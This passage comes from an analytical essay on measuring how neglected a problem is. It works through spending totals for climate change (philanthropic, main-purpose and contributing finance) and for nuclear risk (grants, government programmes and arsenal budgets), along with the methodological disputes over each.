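A researcher who prefers to report the $0.5 billion can reach the same answer by dividing solvability by three. If returns are logarithmic in the effective base of $1.5 billion, a 1% increase in direct effort raises that base by only a third of 1%. So if marginal solvability on the effective base is s, solvability on the direct base is s/3. Dividing s/3 by $0.5 billion gives the same result as dividing s by $1.5 billion. The correction is about one point on the scoring scale.

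The weight affects this calculation more than anything else, and it is usually a guess. At a weight of 0.2%, the effective base is $0.6 billion, and counting only direct effort is nearly right. At 20%, the base is $10.5 billion, and doing so overstates neglectedness 21-fold. Both counts are crude, but counting only direct effort is more accurate than counting everything when the weight is below about 9%, and less accurate when it is higher.

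Two commenters on Linsefors's *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* (2023) disagreed about what counts as spending on AI safety. One suggested that all $203 billion of Alphabet's 2022 operating expenses could be counted, since Google's parent company does not want to end the world and programmers spend their working lives trying to make code do what they want. The other replied that only a tiny fraction of the staff worked on alignment, and put all spending on AI safety at a few hundred million dollars. Counting Alphabet's whole budget is absurd, but leaving all of it out isn't obviously right either. At a weight of 0.1%, it would add about $200 million, as much as some estimates of the entire field's spending at the time.

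A discounted spending figure, such as the $1 billion for nuclear risk, has already been reduced because much of the work is indirect. The solvability score used with it should therefore be based on doubling the discounted effort. Lowering that score because the work is indirect would correct for the same thing twice.

### Money that makes the risk worse

Some spending raises these risks. Energy companies open oil fields, AI companies build more capable systems, and nuclear-armed states maintain their arsenals. One might subtract this spending from the total spent on reducing risk and treat the remainder as the world's net effort.

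For climate change, the remainder would be close to zero. *The Cost of Fossil Fuel Reliance*, from the think tank IISD, counts $1.5 trillion of government support for fossil fuels in 2023. Subtracting that from the $1.6 trillion of climate finance quoted earlier leaves $0.1 trillion, which makes the problem look 16 times as neglected. Subtracting private investment in oil, gas and coal as well would almost certainly make the total negative.

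Logarithmic returns don't work when the net total is negative. The logarithm of a negative number isn't a real number, and the value of the next dollar, a/R, becomes negative, which implies that spending on protection increases the harm. The results are also implausible when the total is just above zero. With $10 billion of protective spending and $9 billion of risk-raising spending, the net total is $1 billion. If the risk-raising spending grows to $9.99 billion, the net total falls to $10 million, and under the formula the next protective dollar becomes 100 times as valuable. Another $20 million of risk-raising spending takes the total to −$10 million, and the formula then implies that the next protective dollar does great damage.

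Subtracting harmful investment from protective spending is a mistake because protective spending is a proxy for how many of the good opportunities people have already taken. A new oil field increases future harm, so its effect belongs in scale. It doesn't undo past battery research or make the easy discoveries available again. If investment in a dangerous technology raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 4%, scale doubles and the next protective dollar is worth twice as much, other things equal, but neglectedness doesn't change. Raising the risk estimate and also subtracting the investment counts the same investment twice.

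Opponents can also make a problem harder to solve. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* expects technology companies to respond to a large campaign for AI policy with more lobbying. It still recommends funding such campaigns, partly because the lobbying would at least cost the companies money. If their response cancelled 60% of what an extra dollar of advocacy achieves, solvability should be 60% lower. A fixed deduction from the spending total can't represent this, because the lobbying budget depends on the size of the campaign.

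The case for netting off is stronger when the opposing sides share a goal. Some climate campaigners promote nuclear power or geoengineering (deliberate large-scale interference with the climate to limit warming), and others fight them. *Against neglectedness* objects that even if these campaigns cancelled perfectly, the 80,000 Hours definition would count both budgets and make climate change look less neglected. This is a fair criticism of a raw total, but giving both campaigns a weight near zero in the effective base fixes the problem, and weights can never push the total below zero.

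Campaigners also compare spending with the amount a problem supposedly requires. *Everything is neglected* (2026) gives as a typical claim that stopping climate change would take $9.2 trillion a year and "we are only spending $15 billion", and argues that such claims are of little use for decisions. If anything, a large requirement is a reason to expect each dollar to achieve less. The claim also seems to compare figures that cover different funders, since $15 billion is roughly the size of a philanthropic total, while the $9.2 trillion would have to come from funders of every kind. The requirement is about 600 times the $15 billion, but only about six times the $1.6 trillion of climate finance.

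### Scoring solutions instead of problems

Some critics object to scoring problems. Linsefors proposes redefining neglectedness as the money or people devoted to a particular solution, because a well-funded problem can have effective solutions that hardly anyone funds. Donors and governments spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small part of that goes to limiting the damage, for instance by finding foods that people could produce without sunlight. Even the 80,000 Hours example of a crowded cause, mass immunisation of children, is a solution to the problem of disease.

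The proposal has drawbacks, some of which Linsefors admits. There are far more solutions than problems, and solutions nobody has thought of can't be listed. Neglectedness is also measured for a single solution while scale is measured for the whole problem, which is a version of the mismatch described at the start of this section. If a field receives $300 million a year and emergency food research receives $3 million of it, the research is 100 times as neglected as the field. But it can't prevent the deaths from blast and fire. If it could prevent at most a fifth of the total harm, its advantage in harm per dollar is at most 20-fold, not 100-fold.

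Money spent on other solutions also affects that harm. One commenter notes that if diplomats make nuclear war less likely, emergency food becomes less valuable because people are less likely to need it. Spending on prevention therefore matters even to a donor who is considering only food research.

A solution may also be neglected for a good reason, especially when the problem it addresses is well funded. Another commenter, who works in biotechnology, describes a start-up that has almost no competitors using its technique for detecting molecules, but a great many selling laboratory tests. A donor who finds a neglected solution should check whether other people are already meeting the same need by different means.

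The main reply to Linsefors is that problems are just clusters of solutions, and that people may define a problem as broadly or narrowly as helps them plan. They can narrow international development to global health, then to malaria, malaria nets, and nets in a single village. Someone choosing a career can reasonably aim at a problem for 10 or 20 years, but the best solution will probably change in that time. Scoring solutions makes more sense for a donor choosing a grant this year.

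Scoring solutions also requires careful accounting. Linsefors describes preserving rainforests as a neglected solution to climate change, with only a few organisations working on it. A commenter who follows climate philanthropy replies that almost nothing in that field is as well funded as natural solutions of this kind.

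## Counting climate money

Two long-running series cover climate spending. One, which began in 2020, counts donations. The other, which began in 2011, counts nearly all investment that cuts emissions or helps people adapt to warming. Spending whose main purpose is to address climate change is a category between the two in scope. Nobody publishes a regular total for it, so researchers have to assemble one, mostly from parts of the investment series.

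| Spending boundary | Total for 2024 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic, foundations only | About $7 billion | Grant records |
| Philanthropic, with individual donors | $13–19 billion | Grant records plus a rough estimate of private gifts |
| Main-purpose | About $200 billion, but possibly $90–480 billion | Grants and cheap public loans |
| Contributing | $2,008 billion | Project records and market data |

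The largest total is nearly 300 times the smallest.

### Foundations and individual donors

Foundations gave about $6 billion to cut emissions in 2024, 30% more than in 2023, as Menon and Dooley (2026) report in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*. The study they discuss, ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), adds gifts from individuals, for a total of $11.7–18.4 billion. Individuals therefore gave roughly $6–12 billion, and nearly all of the uncertainty in the total comes from their gifts.

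*Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024) uses a method explained in an annex to the previous edition. For foundations, it combines data from more than 90 large climate funders with information from websites, tax forms and partners' databases. It counts payments instead of pledges where possible. If a grant's length is unknown, it counts the full amount in the first year, which can inflate that year's total. It describes its 2023 figure of $4.8 billion as a minimum because some funders are bound to be missing.

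There are no comparable records for individual donors. ClimateWorks starts from market-sizing research by two firms, Barton Consulting and Wealth-X, which estimates the total instead of adding up gifts. For 2023, the firms' midpoint was $10.5 billion, excluding very large gifts, which they put at $215 million to $1.9 billion. After further checks, ClimateWorks settled on $5 billion to $11 billion, including the large gifts. The firms' midpoint plus their lowest figure for large gifts is $10.7 billion, almost at the top of that range, so ClimateWorks evidently thinks the firms' estimates are more likely to be too high than too low.

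The range is wide because climate gifts are a small share of a very large sum. Individuals gave an estimated $567 billion to all causes in 2023, of which $5 billion is 0.9% and $11 billion is 1.9%. An error of about one percentage point in that share could produce the whole range. Esmaeili and colleagues attribute the difficulty to differences in tax reporting, geographic definitions and data availability. The purpose of a gift is also often unclear. For example, a donation to a wildlife charity that protects forests could reasonably count as climate giving or not.

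ClimateWorks puts the 2024 total at about 2.1% of all giving, above 2% for the first time. The share may exceed 2% only at the top of the range. If worldwide giving in 2024 was similar to the roughly $885 billion given in 2023, $18.4 billion would be 2.1% of it, but $11.7 billion would be only 1.3%.

These figures cover only efforts to cut emissions. ClimateWorks counts adaptation separately, and Hitt, Esmaeili and colleagues estimate in *Foundation funding for climate change adaptation and resilience 2025* (2025) that foundations gave $870 million for adaptation in 2024. They had detailed data from 40 foundations and don't regard the count as complete. A rougher survey a year earlier had put the 2023 total at $600–700 million, which the better data raised to $790 million.

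Labelling affects the adaptation figure too. The Gates Foundation committed $1.4 billion between 2022 and 2025 to help small farmers cope with a changing climate. If spread evenly, that is $350 million a year, equivalent to 40% of the 2024 total. Hitt and colleagues say this work is closely tied to the foundation's long-standing agricultural programme, which the foundation now describes in terms of climate resilience. Some of the recorded growth in adaptation giving may therefore be older work under a new description.

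Adding the two gives about $7 billion from foundations, or $13–19 billion including individuals' gifts. A few grants may appear in both figures, because better farming can both cut emissions and protect harvests. The larger total leaves out individuals' gifts for adaptation. The $7 billion figure is better for comparison with a cause whose total includes only foundation grants.

### How the $2 trillion total is built

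*Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026* (Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) counts $2.008 trillion of climate finance in 2024. 80,000 Hours uses $1.6 trillion, which is close to the report's figure for 2022. The manual for the previous edition, Climate Policy Initiative's *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2025* (2025), describes four steps.

1. Collect records of individual projects. These come from commercial databases of wind and solar farms, surveys of development banks, and aid records. If an aid project has climate only as a "significant" objective, the compilers count a percentage that depends on the donor country.
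2. Fill the gaps with market data. Nobody lists every heat pump or roof panel, so the compilers estimate such purchases. Their database of battery storage gives capacity but not cost, and they supply the cost from typical installation prices.
3. Remove duplicates. When two sources overlap, the compilers keep the more detailed one and subtract its value from the other. For example, they subtract their own figure for solar water heaters from the International Energy Agency's total for efficient buildings.
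4. Compare the results with outside benchmarks and investigate any large differences.

The total is therefore less purely "project-level" than its reputation suggests, especially for buildings and household purchases.

Climate Policy Initiative counts money when somebody commits it, and counts loans in full. It credits the money to whoever committed it, not to an intermediary that passes it on. It excludes resales of existing assets, nuclear power, fossil fuels and plug-in hybrid cars. It also excludes guarantees and insurance, which may never pay out. It counts power lines only if they connect to renewable plants, because it is hard to tell how much an ordinary line helps clean energy.

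To avoid double counting, the compilers also exclude spending on research, factories and feed-in tariffs, which guarantee a price for clean electricity. A battery maker recovers the cost of its research and factories through the price of its batteries, and the total includes that price once the batteries are installed. A feed-in tariff repays an investor for a solar farm that the compilers have already counted. This reasoning is sound for tariffs and most factories, but weaker for research, because buyers never pay for failed projects or for publicly funded work that companies use for free. The total therefore misses some early research, which is the kind of work that uses up good opportunities.

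On balance, the exclusions probably make the total too low as a measure of contributing spending. Abraham and colleagues give provisional figures for some of the missing spending: $121 billion for grids, $102 billion for metro systems and $17–25 billion for households' own adaptation measures. Including these would raise the 2024 total to about $2.25 trillion.

The International Energy Agency's figure for clean energy investment in 2024 is $2,031 billion, 1% more than the $2,008 billion, but the two are close largely by coincidence. The agency includes $388 billion for grids and $72 billion for nuclear and other clean power, almost none of which is in the $2,008 billion. But it includes much less than the other total for transport and renewable power, and nothing for adaptation.

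The series also changes as the data improve. The 2026 edition raised the figure for 2019 from $900 billion to $1 trillion and slightly lowered the figure for 2023, so estimated growth over those four years fell from 111% to 89%. Trends are best measured using figures from a single edition.

The preliminary estimate of climate finance for 2025 is $2.06 trillion. Only five of the 22 datasets had complete figures for that year, and those five had accounted for 22% of the finance in earlier years. The compilers estimated most of the rest using growth rates from other research, and assumed that some items had not changed. The 2024 figure is therefore safer for comparisons.

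### Who pays, and on what terms

About 62% of the money in 2024 was private. Banks and other commercial lenders provided $572 billion, households $333 billion and companies $327 billion. State-owned banks and businesses, which often operate commercially, provided $329 billion, the most of any public source. Abraham and colleagues attribute 72% of this to China.

The terms on which people provide the money say more about its purpose.

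| Terms | 2024, $ billion | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 134 | 7% |
| Public loans on concessional (below-market) terms | 51 | 3% |
| Other public loans to projects | 296 | 15% |
| Commercial debt | 708 | 35% |
| Households' purchases, not financed by debt | 332 | 17% |
| Other equity, such as companies' own funds | 481 | 24% |
| Unknown | 6 | Under 1% |

Grants and concessional loans make up only 9% of climate finance. Most of the rest comes from investors who expect a return or from households that want a car or cheaper electricity. Electric vehicles account for a third of the household portion, and small solar systems for another quarter.

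### The total at extra cost

The $2,008 billion figure includes the full cost of some items and only the extra cost of others. For efficient buildings and industry, which make up $386 billion of it, the compilers count refurbishments in full but only the additional cost of new efficient equipment. They count the whole price of an electric car, including the part that any car would have cost.

The International Energy Agency counts only the additional cost of efficient vehicles, and arrives at $312 billion for transport, against $492 billion in the other series. The two transport figures also differ in scope, since the larger one includes railways and waterways, but swapping them gives a first idea of the effect:

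2,008 − 492 + 312 = $1,828 billion

Renewable power is harder. It accounts for $899 billion, all at full cost, and Abraham and colleagues note that most new large renewable plants now produce electricity more cheaply than new fossil-fuel plants, averaged over the life of the plant. By that standard, the extra cost of a typical solar farm is zero or less. Setting all renewable power to zero gives

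1,828 − 899 = $929 billion

This overcorrects, because the $899 billion also includes hydrogen and biofuels, and some projects cost more than the fossil alternative. The extra-cost total is probably between these two figures. Even the lower one reduces the headline total by only 54%, or 0.7 points on the crowdedness scale. For climate change, the choice between full and extra cost matters much less than the choice of boundary.

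### India's objections

India has challenged the $2 trillion figure in a submission to the UN climate convention, *Methodological Considerations on the Climate Policy Initiative's Global Landscape of Climate Finance*. India asks the UN's Standing Committee on Finance to examine the method, seek changes or produce its own estimates. The committee is expected to draw on the series for its next assessment of climate finance.

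The main complaint about the $2 trillion total is that it mostly counts domestic spending, so readers might wrongly conclude that the world has already met its two goals for funding developing countries. Rich countries have agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year for these countries by 2035, within a wider aim of $1.3 trillion from all sources. About 85% of the money in the total stays in the country where it is raised, and China's domestic spending alone comes to $731 billion. From the same data, India calculates that only $58.7 billion went from advanced to developing economies as grants, concessional loans and equity, and it wants that figure published beside the total.

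The submission also criticises the definitions and data. Climate Policy Initiative uses its own working definition of climate finance, and groups countries by the International Monetary Fund's categories instead of those in the climate treaty. Some money goes to several regions and can't be assigned to a country group. The total counts commitments, some of which may never be spent.

Climate Policy Initiative doesn't appear to have replied in public, but it had already addressed some of the criticism in its manual. It includes domestic money because climate change is a global problem that requires investment everywhere. It agrees that payments would more accurately measure the resources used in a given year, but says that no consistent payment data exist across so many organisations.

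India is right that the total is little evidence of whether rich countries have kept their promises, but it can still be used to measure neglectedness, because a Chinese solar farm cuts emissions whoever pays for it. It does matter for this purpose that the total counts commitments rather than actual spending. If all the money were spent two years after it was committed, spending in 2024 would equal the commitments of 2022, which were $1,627 billion, or 19% less than those of 2024. The real gap should be smaller, since people pay for cars and solar panels almost immediately, though cancelled projects would widen it.

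### A range for main-purpose spending

Grants and concessional loans are the best starting point for estimating main-purpose spending, because their providers give money away or lend it on below-market terms. They totaled $185 billion in 2024, counting loans at face value.

Adding the $140 billion that governments spent from their budgets to the $185 billion would probably count much of it twice. The data divide the same $2,008 billion once by payer and once by type of finance, and governments probably pay out much of their $140 billion as grants. Nearly all of the $3.4 billion from multilateral climate funds is also already in the $185 billion, since $1.8 billion of it is grants and $1.3 billion is concessional loans. Donations add $7–19 billion, less whatever the grant figure already includes. This gives a working total of about $200 billion.

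The true figure could be much lower. Some of these grants probably pay for railways, whose main purpose is to carry passengers. The figure also includes a percentage of the cost of aid projects with climate as a secondary objective, which a strict main-purpose rule would exclude. If only half of the grants and concessional loans had climate as their main purpose, the total would be about $90 billion.

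The total could also be much higher. Public banks lent another $296 billion to projects on ordinary terms, which are often better than the borrower could have found elsewhere. Some of that lending exists mainly to cut emissions, and including all of it would raise the total to about $480 billion. The total could be higher still, because the underlying data leave out feed-in tariffs and research. Leaving out tariffs makes sense in a count of solar farms, but a count of what governments pay to cut emissions should include them. A researcher who has national figures for such subsidies should add them here and leave out the solar farms.

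Totals for climate aid to developing countries can depend heavily on how loans are counted. The OECD puts the climate finance that developed countries provided and mobilised for developing countries in 2024 at $136.7 billion. *Climate Finance Short-Changed, 2026 Update* (Kowalzig, Cherry-Virdee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the charity Oxfam, reduces this to $32.5–44.5 billion.

They first discount projects that are only partly about the climate. Their low estimate counts 85% of a project with a "principal" climate objective, as Switzerland does, and 30% of one with a "significant" objective, as Canada and New Zealand do. Then they replace each loan with its grant equivalent, the amount the lender gives up compared with lending at market rates. Most of the reduction comes from this second step. Some loans to developing countries even earn the lender a profit.

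Kowalzig and colleagues want to know how much rich countries have sacrificed, and the grant equivalent is the right measure of that, but neglectedness should be judged by face value. India's figure of $58.7 billion lies between the Oxfam range and the official total partly because it excludes ordinary loans but counts concessional loans in full.

The main-purpose figure is the least certain of the three climate totals, with a high end about five times its low end. On the crowdedness scale, it runs from about 0.1 down to −1.4. It is precise enough to compare climate with another cause when the two differ by a factor of 100, but not when they differ by a factor of three.

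### Investment in fossil fuels

The International Energy Agency puts investment in fossil fuels at $1,201 billion in 2024, or about 59 cents for every dollar it counts as clean energy investment. This spending raises climate risk, so it affects the scale of the problem but is not included in the totals above.

The agency's figure covers what companies and states spend on new equipment, while the $1.5 trillion that IISD reports for 2023 is government support for fossil fuels. Adding the two would count a subsidy twice whenever it helped to pay for a new well.

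## Counting nuclear risk money

Nobody tracks spending on nuclear risk the way Climate Policy Initiative tracks climate finance. Foundations report grants to a shared database, governments spread the relevant programmes across several ministries, and the best-known worldwide total covers what nuclear-armed states spend on the weapons themselves. The totals are therefore rougher than those for climate, and the widest includes weapons spending, which counts as reducing risk only if nuclear arsenals make war less likely.

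| Spending boundary | Annual total | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropic | About $30 million, possibly $17–50 million | Mostly foundation grants |
| Main-purpose | About $2.9 billion counted, possibly $10 billion in all | Grants, US nonproliferation programmes, international bodies |
| Contributing | Anywhere from $2.9 billion to $129 billion | The above, plus whatever part of arsenal spending lowers the risk |

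### Where the $30 million comes from

In *Nuclear security seems like an interesting funding gap*, Todd (2024) says philanthropic funding fell from $50 million a year to $30 million when the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest donor, left the field. The film *Oppenheimer* cost more than three times the lower amount. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk* also gives a funding figure of $30 million.

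This figure seems to come from a subtraction rather than a count of recent grants. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) used the database of the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of foundations, and found that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues between 2014 and 2020. About $15 million of that came from MacArthur, which leaves $32 million from other donors. That is a good estimate of today's giving only if those donors still give as much as they averaged in those years.

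*What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists a database's annual totals for that funding.

| Year | Grants, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2016 | 45.9 |
| 2017 | 72.9 |
| 2018 | 83.7 |
| 2019 | 49.8 |
| 2020 | 33.5 |
| 2021 | 27.2 |

The total fell by two-thirds between 2018 and 2021, while MacArthur was still making grants. If MacArthur gave $10 million in 2021, its average for those last years, other donors gave about $17 million. MacArthur's own estimate that it provided around 45% of philanthropic funding gives a similar amount. If $15 million was 45% of the total, other donors gave about $18 million. The 2021 figure may be too low because the question dates from 2022, and some funders may not have reported by then.

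The database also contains entries that a careful count would remove. Christian Ruhl, who wrote the Founders Pledge guide, points out that the database's largest nuclear entry is a payment for storing spent reactor fuel in Maryland, made by the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, a now-defunct US government agency. The payment was neither philanthropic nor intended to prevent a war. The database may also count some money twice. It lists a $2.98 million grant to Rutgers in 2017 for research on the effects of nuclear conflict, and $1 million payments in 2019 and 2020 for similar research, which may have been instalments of the 2017 grant.

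Other errors make the total too low. A database of foundation grants leaves out most gifts from individuals and anything that charities spend from savings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington think tank, spent $19.5 million in 2022 against revenue of $14 million, and had net assets of $79 million. Some of that spending went to work on biological threats, but $19.5 million is still a lot for one organisation in a field that supposedly receives $30 million. Adding up organisations' spending instead of foundations' grants would probably give a higher total, perhaps $50 million.

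Because the $30 million includes hardly any individual giving, the climate figure to set beside it is the $7 billion from foundations.

### MacArthur's withdrawal and the donors who remain

According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges*, the foundation had given $460 million over three decades before it began a "big bet" on nuclear weapons in 2015. It spent $100 million on that programme by 2020 and another $30 million on final grants between 2021 and 2023. Articles date the foundation's exit from the field to 2020, June 2021 or July 2021, but its *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field* says it announced the decision to leave in February 2021.

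MacArthur's reasons for leaving affect whether the small budget is a good sign for new donors. An outside evaluation in 2020 found that MacArthur's grantees had done useful work, helping to reduce stocks of weapons-usable material slightly and to keep governments talking. But the evaluators did not see how these results would lead to the programme's goals, which included an international agreement on such material by 2030. This finding counts against that ambitious plan but is only weak evidence against nuclear grantmaking in general. Some people in the field were harsher and thought MacArthur had achieved too little for the money it spent.

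Foundations had been leaving the field for decades. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in international security in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Persbo and Seyle suggest that some funders thought arms control had stalled, and that others turned to terrorism and civil wars. An older count, in GiveWell's *Nuclear security*, found that several major US foundations gave about $30 million a year in total. So $30 million may be close to an earlier level, although GiveWell covered fewer donors.

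Toma expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give $10 million a year. That money was to come from a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in late 2022. Longview had only about $500,000 to allocate to nuclear weapons policy in 2023. Counting the plan as spending would have overstated Longview's contribution about twentyfold.

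Carnegie Corporation of New York (2025) has since announced a consortium of funders, including Founders Pledge and Longview, with up to $10.2 million to give. Up to $4 million of that is Carnegie's own money, over two years. The consortium's first round attracted nearly 500 applications and funded 12 projects for $5.44 million. Spending the full $10.2 million over two years would raise philanthropic spending by about $5 million a year if none of it replaced grants that the members would have made separately, but some of it probably does.

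Carnegie calls itself the largest remaining philanthropic funder of nuclear security, with more than $160 million in grants over four decades, an average of about $4 million a year. That makes it hard to believe that total philanthropic giving is far above $50 million a year, unless individuals give much more than foundations do.

### Government programmes, line by line

Most of the figures below come from the 80,000 Hours nuclear profile, and they are for different years. The State Department figure, which Ruhl cites, is for 2013.

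| Programme | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| US National Nuclear Security Administration: nonproliferation, emergency response and counterterrorism | 2,500 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency: nuclear safety, security and verification (€200 million, at $1.10 to the euro) | 220 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization | 125 |
| US State Department's arms control bureau | 31 |
| UN Office for Disarmament Affairs | 10 |
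| Philanthropic grants | 30 |
| **Total** | **2,916** |

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains American warheads, accounts for $2.5 billion, or 86% of the total. That is a small part of the agency's budget, which the profile gives as $19.8 billion and which goes mostly to modernising weapons. Without the agency's $2.5 billion, the total falls to about $0.4 billion.

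Errors in the smaller budget items have little effect on the total. The atomic energy agency spends much of its €200 million on power station safety, and the UN office also works on biological, chemical and conventional weapons. Leaving out both organizations would lower the total by only 8%. Tripling the State Department figure to bring it up to date would raise the total by 2%.

The table's omissions matter more. It has no figures for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency or for national programmes outside the United States, so their spending should be read as unknown rather than zero. 80,000 Hours guesses that China and Russia spend less than the United States, but perhaps not much less. If each spent $2.5 billion on comparable programmes, the total would be $7.9 billion. 80,000 Hours guesses that all governments together spend about $10 billion, which is possible but would require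 substantial spending by other countries too.

Governments also pay the budgets of the three international bodies, so a researcher who adds more national programmes should leave out those contributions.

The crowdedness score is 3.1 at $2.9 billion and 2 at $10 billion, so a threefold error in the government total changes the score by only about one point. At $30 million, the score is 7.1. As with climate change, the choice of which spending to count matters much more than the gaps in the data.

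### How $10 billion became $1 billion

An earlier version of 80,000 Hours' profile on nuclear war put the resources devoted to preventing it, inside and outside governments, at "probably $10 billion per year or higher". The profile then discounted this to $1–10 billion, partly because much of the money protects a single country or gives it an advantage over another. Much also goes to stopping the spread of weapons, which does little to prevent the most harmful wars, in which states would use hundreds of warheads.

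The 2024 version starts from about $10 billion of government spending and reduces it to about $1 billion. The reasoning is similar, with more emphasis on how much governments spend on countering terrorism and how little they spend on the risk of war between existing nuclear powers. The earlier range allowed for a discount of anywhere from zero to 90%, and the new figure uses the full 90%. This puts it at the bottom of the old range, so someone who sees only the two headline numbers might think spending had fallen.

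80,000 Hours says it is extremely uncertain about the $1 billion figure. It finds the figure reasonable partly because it is close to the organization's guess for discounted spending on pandemic prevention. Since that similarity was a reason for accepting the estimate, it can't also show that the two problems are about equally neglected.

The profile's estimate of 20,000 workers isn't independent evidence either. The profile divides $1 billion in spending by a salary of $50,000, so any error in the spending figure carries over to the number of workers.

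A discount is still justified for someone concerned mainly with the largest wars. In a deliberately simple example from Founders Pledge, a terrorist's bomb kills 100,000 people and an all-out war kills a billion, so preventing the war is 10,000 times as valuable, other things equal. The $2.5 billion American line includes counterterrorism, which by this reasoning should get very little weight. But nobody has published the weights that turn $10 billion into $1 billion, and readers could defend counting anything from perhaps 3% to 50% of the money.

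### Ruhl and Grilo on what belongs in the total

Ruhl and Vasco Grilo, who has used such totals to compare nuclear risk with AI risk, argued about the older $1–10 billion range. The argument began after Todd wrote in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (2024) that nuclear security was getting almost no funding from the effective altruism community (people who try to work out how to do the most good) and perhaps $30 million from all philanthropy. Grilo asked whether Todd meant that there was almost no *philanthropic* funding, since 80,000 Hours counted billions of dollars.

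Ruhl replied that the range was misleading. He guessed that it included nonproliferation, the security of fissile material (the uranium and plutonium used in bombs), reactor safety, and probably the upkeep of parts of the weapons complex. He thought much of this was "at best tangentially related to preventing nuclear war". He said it was like adding spending on AI ethics to spending on more capable AI, then concluding that AI safety isn't neglected. He suggested instead adding up spending by the relevant parts of the State Department and the Pentagon, which he expected to give a much lower number.

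Grilo answered that most of the items on Ruhl's list are relevant to the risk. War becomes more likely as more countries get nuclear weapons, nobody can build a weapon without fissile material, and faulty systems can cause accidents. He also pointed out that 80,000 Hours had described the range as money for preventing nuclear war and had already discounted it.

Grilo is right about nonproliferation and fissile material. A programme to secure plutonium exists mainly to keep it out of bombs, so it is main-purpose spending even if a donor could find something better to fund. Ruhl is right about reactor safety and spent fuel, which mostly concern accidents at power stations. His proposed sum would be low only if it excluded the National Nuclear Security Administration's $2.5 billion. That exclusion is the part of his position that is hardest to defend under a main-purpose rule, though it is easier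 to defend if the harm in question is all-out war between great powers.

Grilo's point about faulty systems widens the count more than the rest of the list does. If preventing accidental explosions counts as reducing nuclear risk, so does some of the spending on warhead maintenance, which is in the arsenal budgets.

The two also differ over discounting. Grilo would not weight money by its effectiveness, because the spending total is supposed to help estimate that effectiveness. This is a reasonable objection to a heavy discount with no published weights. Applied strictly, though, it would count a dollar spent guarding against a dirty bomb the same as a dollar spent on talks between Washington and Moscow.

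Grilo converted the range to a single figure by treating $1 billion and $10 billion as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) and taking the mean, $4.04 billion. Losing all $47 million of philanthropic funding would cut that total by about 1.2%. Ruhl would presumably reply that the $47 million pays for different work. Grilo would prefer to estimate the cost-effectiveness of particular projects rather than use spending as a measure at all.

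### The $118.8 billion spent on weapons

The nine nuclear-armed states spent $118.8 billion on nuclear weapons in 2025, according to a June 2026 report by the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), covered in ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026). That is about 40 times the main-purpose total above and 4,000 times the philanthropic total. The United States spent $69.2 billion, or 58% of the total for the nine states. According to ICAN figures in CP24's *Nuclear weapons spending hits record high amid new 'arms race'*, China spent $13.5 billion, Britain $12.6 billion and Russia $9.5 billion, and worldwide spending rose 19% from 2024.

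These sums are a poor guide to how dangerous each arsenal is. Britain spent more than Russia, although Russia has more than 5,000 warheads and Britain has far fewer. Prices and cost overruns explain some of the differences. The projected cost of Sentinel, a new American missile, has risen by about $24 billion without making the arsenal larger.

It is better to leave the $118.8 billion for arsenals out of main-purpose spending and decide how to treat it under the wider boundary. A defence ministry might say that its whole arsenal exists to prevent nuclear war. But UN statisticians are considering a rule that would classify activities first by what they technically do, and this money builds and operates weapons. Its purpose is also to protect one country or alliance, which may or may not make the world safer. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar cited by 80,000 Hours, says that competition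 between the US Navy, Army and Air Force shapes American military spending far more than broad strategy does.

### Whether arsenals lower or raise the risk

The argument that arsenal spending lowers the risk rests mostly on deterrence. A government that expects devastating retaliation has a strong reason not to attack first, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Founders Pledge adds that today's distribution of weapons may be one of the more stable ones available. Deep cuts might make a war worse, because a state with few warheads may aim them at cities rather than at the other side's forces.

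Some of the money also pays for safer warheads and more reliable sensors, which make accidents and false alarms less likely whatever one thinks of deterrence. In 1961, two nuclear bombs fell from an American aircraft over North Carolina, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. In 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment signaled that five American missiles were on their way, and a duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

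The opposing case is that new weapons start arms races and can make a first strike more tempting. If one country buys missile defences, or weapons accurate enough to destroy its rival's missiles in their silos, the rival can no longer be sure it could retaliate. It may then build more warheads, or plan to launch them sooner in a crisis. ICAN says a new arms race has begun. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reports that the world's stockpile has fallen to 12,187 warheads, but the number available for use has risen to 9,745. SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, told AFP that nuclear dangers are growing despite the smaller stockpile.

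ICAN campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons, so its view of the effect of spending on them is to be expected. Governments also buy more weapons when they are frightened, so a rise in both spending and tension doesn't show that the spending caused the tension. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is also weak evidence for deterrence, because luck could have produced the same record. Founders Pledge concludes that experts often don't even know whether a given measure would raise or lower the risk.

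Experts can disagree about whether a particular weapon is destabilising. 80,000 Hours thinks an American nuclear cruise missile launched from ships would be, because an enemy couldn't tell whether an incoming missile was nuclear or where it was going. After 80,000 Hours published its profile, an expert wrote to argue the opposite, saying that American bombers already create more of that ambiguity and that a smaller weapon would let the United States answer a limited attack without escalating. 80,000 Hours still leans towards its original view but isn't sure.

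For the contributing total, let *w* be the share of arsenal spending that lowers the risk. Then

contributing spending = $2.9bn + *w* × $118.8bn

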